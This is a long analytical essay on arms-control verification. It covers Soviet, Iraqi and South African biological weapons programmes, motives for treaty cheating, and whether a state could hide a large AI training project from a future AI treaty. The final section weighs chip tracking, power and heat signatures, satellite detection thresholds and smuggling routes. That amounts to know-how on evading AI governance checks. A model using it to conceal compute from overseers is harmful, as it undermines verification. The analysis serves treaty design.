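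Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had quietly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. They published their findings when it was safe to do so. The samples showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria, whereas people who catch anthrax from meat usually fall ill in the gut. Meselson took a team to the city, where they interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind from the military institute. The team published the map in 1994. By then President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979, had admitted that the military was responsible.

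Outsiders took about thirteen years to settle the cause of an accident that had killed dozens of people in a large city, and they could still have trouble doing so today. In October 2026, *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reported on the death of a worker at a Russian anti-plague institute. Russia's anti-plague institutes have done a lot to prevent outbreaks, but they also supported the Soviet weapons programme. Russia denied that the worker had died of plague. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to know what had caused her pneumonia, and why Russia had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency on plague* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reported that the United States was also pressing Moscow for more information. The concern is about a laboratory accident, not weapons, but here too the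 government controls most of the medical evidence.

### Two defectors and a confession

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a front for a huge weapons programme. Western agencies had long suspected the Soviet military institutes but had badly underestimated the civilian side. Britain and the United States complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that seemed far too large for defensive research. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some areas.

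Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, joined a Soviet return visit to American sites that December. He later wrote that he found no weapons programme there, and in 1992 he left for the United States. That April, Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme and ordered his officials to dismantle it.

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their biological sites to one another, starting with civilian ones. British and American teams visited several former Biopreparat plants over the next two years, and Russian teams went to sites in the West, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the talks had petered out by about 1996. American and Russian officers met in December 1998 and agreed in principle to exchange visits to military laboratories. In its annual report on arms control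 compliance, the U.S. State Department (2025) still describes the main Russian military sites as inaccessible.

These talks had advantages that inspectors rarely get. The Russian president had admitted to the programme, two senior insiders had described it in detail, and the governments were on unusually friendly terms. The talks still failed to gain access to the military institutes, which is a bad sign for any agreement that depends on getting into such places.

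### Iraq's import records

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire required it to. By then it had done most of its biological weapons work, which went against a treaty it had signed but was not yet fully bound by. It violated its obligations more clearly from April 1991, when it told the UN that it had no biological weapons. For the next four years, it denied having produced any.

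In 1991, UN inspectors visited a plant at Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and the inspectors could not prove otherwise.

UN inspectors made progress in 1994 and 1995 by asking foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq. The companies' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, in the late 1980s. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, but Iraq's hospitals needed only about 200 kg a year, so the country had bought about 200 years' supply of a product that spoils within a few years. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. Its officials said they had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it there.

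On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads.

The growth medium investigation is the closest that biological inspectors have come to the way the IAEA tracks uranium. But the inspectors depended on foreign suppliers to share their records, and the records showed only that Iraq had far too much medium, not what it had done with it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Iraq also made a deal with a Russian delegation in July 1995, the month of its first admission, for a 5,000-litre fermenter, supposedly for making animal feed. Inspectors found the paperwork two years later, and in 1999 it was still unclear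 whether Russia had delivered the fermenter.

### Project Coast

South Africa's apartheid government also ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast. The country had not joined the nuclear treaty when it built its bombs, but it had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, so Project Coast violated a treaty it had joined.

A military doctor called Wouter Basson ran the project from 1981 through front companies, including a laboratory near Pretoria that looked like an ordinary private research business. The project's biological work was tiny by Soviet standards and aimed more at killing individual opponents of the government than at fighting battles.

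American and British intelligence learned enough about Project Coast to complain to the South African government by 1994. Most of the details became public only after police arrested Basson in 1997 on suspicion of selling ecstasy and found trunks full of project documents. The next year some of his scientists testified before South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

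### Why was this ban easier to evade than the nuclear one?

Biological weapons need no material as scarce or as easy to track as uranium or plutonium. Dangerous microbes exist in nature, multiply and give off no radiation to detect, so a count of frozen stocks may mean little a month later. The IAEA's "significant quantity" for uranium has no useful equivalent for bacteria that double in number within an hour.

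The equipment also reveals less about its purpose than nuclear equipment does. A centrifuge plant produces uranium for reactor fuel or bombs, whereas a fermenter might be making vaccines, yeast or animal feed. The work can fit into an ordinary building, as it did in South Africa. But many of the Soviet Biopreparat sites were large enough for satellites to photograph, and Western analysts still could not tell from above what the people inside were doing.

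The treaty has no inspectorate, so members rely mainly on forms they fill in themselves. Since 1987 they have agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and past programmes. According to the U.S. State Department, just over 110 of 186 members did so for 2024. Russia regularly reports that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research, which an honest member with nothing to report could also write. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an essay from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that without verification the dual-use nature of biotechnology weakens deterrence as well as detection.

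All this makes it impossible to estimate how many members cheat, even as roughly as one can for the nuclear treaty. Cheating may be less common than the lack of inspectors suggests. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from Geneva by the researcher Richard Guthrie, notes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. It probably also helped that militaries doubted the weapons' usefulness, since disease spreads slowly and can infect the attacker's own side.

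### The verification protocol

Between 1995 and 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. By the spring of 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence work, their highest-security laboratories and some of their vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have routinely visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations at a member's request.

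In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said redrafting could not fix it. The talks required consensus, so the rejection ended them.

American drug companies feared that visitors would learn valuable secrets by seeing which microbes and equipment the companies used. They also worried that a false accusation could ruin a company's reputation. Pfizer's bad experience with the Russian visits had hardened the industry's attitude. Defence officials did not want to reveal which diseases the country was preparing for, since an enemy could work out which ones it was neglecting. Some officials also argued that the visits would catch nobody, because a violator could explain away whatever the inspectors saw, and that they would give honest members a false sense of safety.

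Supporters of the protocol, including most of America's European allies, replied that no inspection system catches everyone. They argued that false declarations would give investigators something to check, and that the risk of a visit would make cheating harder. The 1991 tour of Biopreparat supports the sceptics, since experts who knew what to look for still came away with denials. The Iraqi case gives some support to the protocol's backers, but inspectors there had years on the ground and powers that no government would accept voluntarily. The draft protocol would probably have been too weak to expose a determined Soviet Union, but it might still have caused trouble for a smaller or less careful violator.

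In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, which some arms control experts thought came close to breaking the convention. The government said the projects were purely defensive and therefore legal. Inspectors would have had to settle such questions by judging the government's purpose.

### The talks in 2026

The convention's members largely avoided verification for the next two decades. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus and has to report before a review conference in 2027.

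The group held its second-to-last session in Geneva in August 2026. CBW Events reports that delegates ended it having agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, but the agreement on each part lapses if the group cannot agree on the whole. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a separate dispute over trade. Some members want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons.

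Delegates made progress on a body that would advise members on new science. But even a complete agreement on verification would only set up another working group to discuss what verification might involve, with no inspections. Delegates still disagree about whether the group's results could be binding.

The group has only five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was still optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

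### Who accuses whom today?

The U.S. State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the convention now. It alleges that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that North Korea has had an offensive programme since before it joined in 1987. The accusation against Russia rests partly on the renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once developed viruses as weapons. Both governments deny having biological weapons. Russia says its military laboratories do defensive work, and the renovation alone doesn't show whether that is true.

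American officials are more cautious about Iran and China. They say some Iranian research raises concerns, but concede that they find it hard to tell legal public health and defensive work from work the convention bans. They do not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open. Iran said in earlier declarations that it had carried out only "some defensive studies".

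The US State Department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in November 1984, so if this is right, it violated the convention for at least a few years. The department is also suspicious of Chinese military research on marine toxins. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has consistently stood for the complete prohibition and destruction of all weapons of mass destruction.

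In 2022 Russia complained to the UN Security Council that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work. It was the first time any member of the convention had used its formal complaint procedure. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the Council's other ten members abstained. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Russia revived the charge in June 2026, after the US Director of National Intelligence released documents about the laboratories. Russia's defence ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases.

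Ukraine denies the charge and says the laboratories protect public health. The map does not show who is right, because a laboratory that monitors plague has to handle it. The same objection applies to some of the American evidence against other countries. Without agreed inspections, each government can keep repeating its accusations, and neutral states have no good way to check them.

### Forbidden work that looked permitted

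Some Soviet weapons scientists did not realise at first that they were working on weapons. Smithson (1999) interviewed several of them in Moscow for *Toxic Archipelago*. Recruiters had approached the best graduates with offers of advanced research, high pay and further study. Two arrived for their first day without knowing that they would handle dangerous diseases, and one was shocked to see the sealed doors of a high-security laboratory. The director of one institute said it took him about two years to realise that his research was part of a weapons project. The authorities told him officially only later, and the KGB then stopped him from attending conferences abroad.

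AI research has a similar problem. An engineer who makes a model better at writing software may be helping with a permitted product or a forbidden one, and may not know which. Both kinds of work can use the same chips and much the same code, so inspectors could count every chip in the building without learning which kind was being done.

People with inside knowledge did most to expose the biological programmes. Satellites photographed Soviet sites for years without revealing what Pasechnik could explain in a few conversations. Even the scientific proof about Sverdlovsk relied on two pathologists who had saved their samples. The main exception is Iraq's growth medium, which inspectors learned about from sales records.

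But insiders may take a long time to come forward. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet it had existed for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. Many employees knew only their own small part of the work, and those who knew more had good salaries and privileges to lose. Smithson heard that scientists could refuse to work at a weapons institute, or leave one, but that doing either undoubtedly hurt their careers. According to the U.S. State Department, Russian law now makes it a crime to disclose information about the old Soviet programme.

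## Why do states break away after promising not to?

A state may lie when it makes the promise, or a new government may inherit a promise it didn't make. The Soviet Union decided to violate the ban on biological weapons before signing it. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a little over three months before the signing. In Iran, the Shah's government joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, and the revolutionary government that replaced it began secret nuclear work in 1985.

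Most research on motives is about why states want nuclear weapons at all, whether or not they have promised to forgo them. The standard starting point is *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996), which disputed the common view that threats to national security explain nearly every case. Sagan, a political scientist, compared three explanations, or "models": security, domestic politics, and norms.

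### Security threats

In the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival has one or may soon get one. A weaker state may instead rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Each state would prefer to be the only nuclear power in its region, but it will do without the bomb if its neighbours do too. A treaty helps by giving it some confidence that they are doing without, or at least enough warning to respond if one breaks out.

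Iran restarted its nuclear programme during its war with Iraq, which had a secret programme too, so the timing fits the security model well. The halt to Iran's warhead design in late 2003 is harder to interpret. American troops had overthrown Saddam Hussein that spring, which removed Iran's old enemy and put a much stronger one across the border. Someone who believes in the security model can cite Saddam's fall to explain why Iran stopped, but could have cited the American troops if Iran had sped up. Sagan criticises this habit of working backwards from a decision to the threat that "must" have caused it. Leaders' own explanations don't settle the matter, because leaders have an interest in saying they acted for the nation's safety.

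### Domestic politics

Weapons programmes also benefit people inside the state. Laboratories gain money and prestige, military services gain new roles, and politicians may gain votes. In Sagan's domestic politics model, these groups play up foreign dangers and lobby for the weapon, and a real threat mainly gives them an opportunity to make their case.

Sagan's best example is India, which tested a nuclear device in May 1974. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not break a promise under it. India had lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. If security had driven India's decision, its government should have rushed to build a bomb or sought firm protection from a nuclear power, but it did neither. Homi Bhabha, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, said India could have a bomb in 18 months, but the prime minister objected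 to the cost, and Bhabha's successor stopped the preparations.

Indian scientists later won over another prime minister, Indira Gandhi, whose popularity had collapsed during a recession. Nobody asked the armed forces how they would use the weapon, and the defence minister reportedly learned of the test only ten days before it. Public support for Gandhi rose by a third in the month after the test, although her government was also breaking a railway strike, which may have helped. Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of what Gandhi was thinking. Still, the ten-year delay between the Chinese and Indian tests is hard to explain if India built its bomb because China had one.

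### Norms and prestige

In Sagan's norms model, a government may want the bomb because it thinks a respectable modern state should have one, much as some poor countries run national airlines that make no commercial sense. Norms can also restrain states if a treaty persuades governments that respectable countries do without the bomb. Sagan adds that such norms rarely spread unless powerful states push them.

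Prestige explains open programmes better than secret ones, because a state can't win admiration for a weapon that others don't know about. It explains almost nothing about the Soviet biological programme, which was secret. The norm against biological weapons did not stop the Soviet leadership, though it gave them a strong reason to lie. Prestige has probably mattered more to Iran's behaviour since its enrichment plants became public. The government created an annual National Nuclear Technology Day to celebrate them, which probably made them harder to give up.

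Farago (2025) defends the security model against Sagan and warns Washington not to rely only on norms or democratic institutions to restrain allies that face growing nuclear threats. That warning is sensible. Domestic politics seems better at explaining when a programme starts and who pushes for it, but a lobby for the bomb would struggle to win support in a country with no enemies.

### Why hide, and what holds states back?

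A state that wants nuclear weapons does not have to build them in secret. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) describes four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding and "sheltered pursuit". In sheltered pursuit, a friendly major power tolerates the programme for its own reasons. The United States tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

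Narang later turned the theory into a decision tree, outlined in an NDU Press book review (2024). Its questions cover the threats a state faces, its defence treaties, whether its politicians agree on building the bomb, and how easily outsiders could stop it. A determined state sprints if it has little to fear from outsiders. Otherwise it looks for a protector, and hides if it cannot find one. Iraq fits this well, because Israel had shown in 1981 that it could destroy a reactor at a known location. A threat meant to prevent a programme may therefore only lead the state to hide it.

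Alliances can remove much of the reason to build a bomb. *Seeking the Bomb*, another review of the same book, from the Arms Control Association, recounts that Japan told Washington it would develop nuclear weapons unless it got an unequivocal American security guarantee. Japan has stayed non-nuclear, with a large civilian nuclear industry as insurance.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. Doubts about American protection encouraged the programme, and South Korea had not fully given it up when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Washington threatened to cut back its military and economic support, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could separate plutonium. The prospect of losing the remaining American protection helped to end the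 programme.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that American sanctions work mainly by deterring countries that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme. The states that fear sanctions most may never start one, so they aren't counted as successes. Sanctions have a poor reputation because North Korea and Iran carried on despite them. Miller's argument is plausible, though nobody can list the programmes that sanctions prevented.

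### The mirror-image motive

A government may also cheat because it believes its rival is already cheating. Analysts use the term "mirror-imaging" for the assumption that an opponent thinks and behaves like oneself.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks while journalists watched. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that this did not impress Moscow. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many former Soviet weapons scientists for a joint book. At briefings, the KGB had told all the interviewees who had worked in secret laboratories that the United States still had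 an offensive programme.

In 1970 an American army journal published a doctor's speculations about future biological weapons. A similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably read the American one that way.

From 1965, the FBI and the US Army also fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg reports that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and that it was over by the middle of the year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deception had backfired.

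The timing is suspicious, since the false messages arrived while Soviet leaders were deciding whether to expand their programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the joint book, quotes the book as calling the operation "a horrendous mistake" and says the operation may have reinforced something the Soviets already believed.

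In 2014 Leitenberg concluded more definitely, after interviewing former Soviet officials and senior weapons scientists, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The deception does not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and Soviet intelligence never identified a location for the supposed programme in the United States. But those papers are weak evidence about a decision made some fifteen years earlier, and the papers from that time are still secret.

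Zilinskas describes strong motives for a weapons programme inside the Soviet system. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West after the government suppressed genetics for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He probably warned the leadership that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. He may also have said that the Central Committee would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Most of the scientists interviewed for the book considered him the most influential person behind the new programme.

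Ovchinnikov's main military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare. Some of Smirnov's colleagues wanted to close his existing programme, which had achieved little in the 1960s and seemed unnecessary when the country had nuclear weapons. Claims of an American biological threat were useful to both men. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated such threats to help secure funding, and Zilinskas believes the most senior intelligence officials must have known that the United States had really ended its biological weapons programme.

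On this evidence, the false belief that the United States had not stopped its own programme probably did more to win support for the Soviet programme than to cause it. Many of the scientists, and perhaps some of the generals, may have thought they were catching up with the Americans. The convention gave the United States no agreed way to prove that it had stopped, so Soviet officials could make that argument whether or not they believed it.

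### Why some technologies are harder to control

Inspections might have eased these suspicions, but governments accept them much more readily for some technologies than for others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the difference to two features of dual-use technology. One is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

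If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more in order to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, they will see many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, so governments are unlikely to allow the inspections. Vaynman and Volpe tested this argument on 24 weapons technologies from the past few centuries.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the economy or armed forces |
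|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Long-range missiles became easier to control by treaty once they were based separately from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch centres. The Americans could tell them apart from above, so they dropped their demand for inspections, which made agreement easier.

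Satellites changed in the opposite way. By the 1970s some spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, and the same spacecraft could have sabotaged it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the table's worst category. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it has serious verification problems. That is fair, but the convention also shows that governments will sometimes sign an agreement they cannot check. Such agreements may be the most tempting to violate, since honest members disarm and violators are unlikely to be caught.

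Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same category as biotechnology, because military and civilian systems will probably look alike and inspectors who could tell them apart would also learn a great deal about other weapons and commercial products. They suggest that governments restrict how states use AI instead of what they build, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

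A cap on the size of training runs would avoid part of this problem. It would apply to every large model, so inspectors would not have to decide which ones were military. But they would still need access to data centres full of commercial and government secrets, and the cap would deny everyone the civilian benefits of larger models.

### A simple condition for cheating

A short formula shows how these motives combine. A state gains by cheating when

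(1 − d)sG > dP + C

where:

- d is the chance that other states detect the programme in time to stop it or cancel out its benefits;
- s is the chance that the programme succeeds if they don't;
- G is the gain from success, compared with keeping the agreement;
- P is the penalty if they do detect it in time;
- C is the cost of the programme, which the state pays either way.

The left side is the gain the state can expect on average, and the right side is the loss. Suppose that s is 0.5, G is 100, P is 40 and C is 5, in any unit. If the chance of detection is 0.4, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100, or 30. The expected loss is 0.4 × 40 + 5, or 21, so cheating is worthwhile. If the chance of detection is 0.6, the gain falls to 20 and the loss rises to 29.

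The two sides are equal when d is 0.5. More generally, cheating pays whenever d is below (sG − C) / (sG + P).

| Situation | G | P | Cheating pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | 0.50 |
| State suspects that a rival is cheating | 130 | 40 | 0.57 |
| Gain doubles | 200 | 40 | 0.68 |
| Gain doubles and penalty rises to match | 200 | 90 | 0.50 |

If a state suspects that its rival is cheating, its own programme becomes more valuable because it also protects the state from falling behind, so G rises to 130 in the second row. An inspection system with a 55 per cent chance of catching a cheat would deter a state that trusts its rival but not one that suspects it. False suspicion can therefore cause real cheating even if the inspectors are as good as before.

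The numbers are invented, and real governments would have to guess them. Leaders act on the chance of detection they believe in, which may be far from the true one. That chance grows the longer a programme runs. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a programme each year, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding it within ten years, so a slow programme is riskier than a quick one. The formula treats the terms as independent, although better concealment may cost more and make success less likely.

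More importantly, the formula treats the state as one person. Ovchinnikov's institutes received money and equipment whether or not the weapons were ever useful, so he gained from spending that was a cost to the state. The penalty would also have fallen mostly on other people. A programme can therefore benefit the people who propose it even when it is a bad bet for the country. The formula also leaves out moral reluctance, unless one counts it as part of the cost, and the choice between cheating secretly and leaving the treaty openly.

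### Would AI make cheating more tempting?

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives reasons to expect a very large G. Countries that agree to stop developing AI would give up faster science, new medical treatments and a great deal of wealth, whereas agreeing to build fewer missiles frees money for something more useful. Goldstein and Salib therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". They also think the first country to build a powerful enough system might gain unassailable military dominance. Even if countries agreed to share models, each side would wonder whether the other was hiding a better one.

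The economic and military gains would probably tempt states in different ways. A government could not sell a forbidden model, or use it openly in hospitals, without other countries asking where it came from, so the economic gain is mainly a reason to leave the agreement openly or press for looser limits. A military lead could stay secret until the government needed it, so it is a stronger reason to break the agreement covertly.

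The gain might also be smaller. If the agreement allowed existing AI, G would include only the extra value of the forbidden model. A lead might also be brief, since rivals could steal the software and copy it at almost no cost. The penalty might be much higher than in the nuclear cases. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country falling behind may attack the leader before it becomes too powerful to stop.

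Fear of losing control of the system could lower G further. Goldstein and Salib worry that developers may fail to align powerful AI with human goals, and that it would then be extremely hard to stop. A government that took this seriously would subtract the expected damage from its gain. Suppose the gain from a working system is 200 and the damage from losing control is 1,000. If leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control, G falls to 100 and the detection threshold returns to 0.50. If they think the chance is 1 per cent, G is 190 and the threshold is about 0.67. At 20 per cent, G is zero, and the government has nothing to gain from cheating even if there is no chance of detection.

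Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about the risk, and their advisers may be the people most eager to build the system. The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging precedent, because after the Sverdlovsk accident the government closed the production plant there and moved the work to Kazakhstan.

Fear also restrains a government less if it expects its rival to build the system anyway. If it believes the rival's AI could escape control just as easily, it will not expect keeping its own promise to protect it from that danger.

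## Could a state hide a breakaway AI project?

A state could probably hide a small AI project for years, but it would struggle to hide one as large as those leading laboratories run today. With no treaty in force, researchers can only estimate this from the traces a project leaves: chips, electricity, heat, buildings, money and people.

### Chips

Chips are the scarce input to an AI project that inspectors would most like to count, much as enriched uranium is for a bomb programme. They give off no radiation, so nobody can detect a crate of them from outside, but very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty body could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

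Older chips are harder to find because nobody tracked them when they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses figures from *AI Chip Owners*, a database run by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, to put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to an owner and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster.

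It is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that only 15 per cent of the stock was in sites that Epoch AI had catalogued, but that figure is already out of date. Epoch AI estimates on its *Methodology* page that by 3 December 2026 the catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Its researchers used satellite images, permits and other public documents, and had no power to inspect anything. But most of the sites are in the United States, and their owners were not trying very hard to hide them.

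American export controls have already partly tested chip tracking. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Trade records point to Malaysia as one likely route. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports. As with Iraq's growth medium, the records don't show where the goods went.

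A treaty should do better than export controls, because it would track individual chips and both governments would have promised to cooperate. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) team that drafted a treaty has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape tracking, while stressing that nobody knows. The smuggling estimates make the upper end of that range more plausible than the lower end, although many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China would willingly declare.

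Even the upper figure is only 2.5 per cent of the 20.2 million. To keep the hidden stock below 100,000, inspectors would have to locate 99.5 per cent of all the chips in the world. Delay makes this harder, because the world keeps adding chips faster. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the amount of new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Once a treaty was in force, a hidden stock would slowly shrink as its chips wore out, whereas highly enriched uranium lasts almost indefinitely.

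### Electricity, heat and buildings

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), or closer to 150 according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). A modern centrifuge plant can enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year using well under one megawatt, so electricity use reveals much more about AI than about enrichment. Data centres also draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors can see records of power use only if the electricity company cooperates.

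Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and satellites can see the equipment that removes it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has cooling towers or large chillers that would normally serve a much bigger building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of many ordinary commercial buildings, and a facility with 100 fits in a shipping container.

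The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in a set of satellite images and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better. The limit will also become less useful as chips improve. Their computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so if this continues, a 10-megawatt site will hold about four times as much computing power in three years as it does now.

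Data centres are legal, so inspectors who find one would also have to establish what it is used for. They could have the same trouble as the analysts who studied satellite photographs of Biopreparat. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Nuclear inspectors can at least take samples, as they did at Al-Kibar, but an empty data centre holds no residue of the models trained there.

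An unusual location would not remove these traces. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could put a large cluster on the seabed, and concluded that this was possible but comparatively unlikely. The heat would be hard to detect, but construction would need specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, which other countries can watch. Repairs would be a bigger problem, because a large cluster needs people nearby to fix it, wherever it is. Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

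### Money and people

H100s sold for very roughly 30,000 dollars each when they were new, so 100,000 of them would cost about 3 billion dollars, not counting the building or power supply. Iraq's secret nuclear programme cost a similar amount. A large country could hide that much in its military budget, as the Soviet Union did with far larger sums. Spending is harder to hide when the state has to buy abroad, as Libya did, because sellers and banks also have records.

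People were the best source of information about the nuclear and biological programmes, and most specialists expect the same for AI. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find a covert project. He suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. He also suggests that governments promise asylum to informants and their families.

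Rewards and asylum might attract another defector like Pasechnik, but Biopreparat kept its secret for about fifteen years before he became the first to come forward. An AI project might be harder to hide, because its staff would come from a fairly small group of researchers whom foreign colleagues know, and some of them would stop publishing at the same time. But it would also need far fewer people than Biopreparat, which might make it easier to hide.

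### How much could a hidden cluster do?

Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100s, which is well within the MIRI team member's range. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), 16 H100s have a combined speed of 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each. The whole cluster could therefore perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a developer might get 40 per cent of this speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

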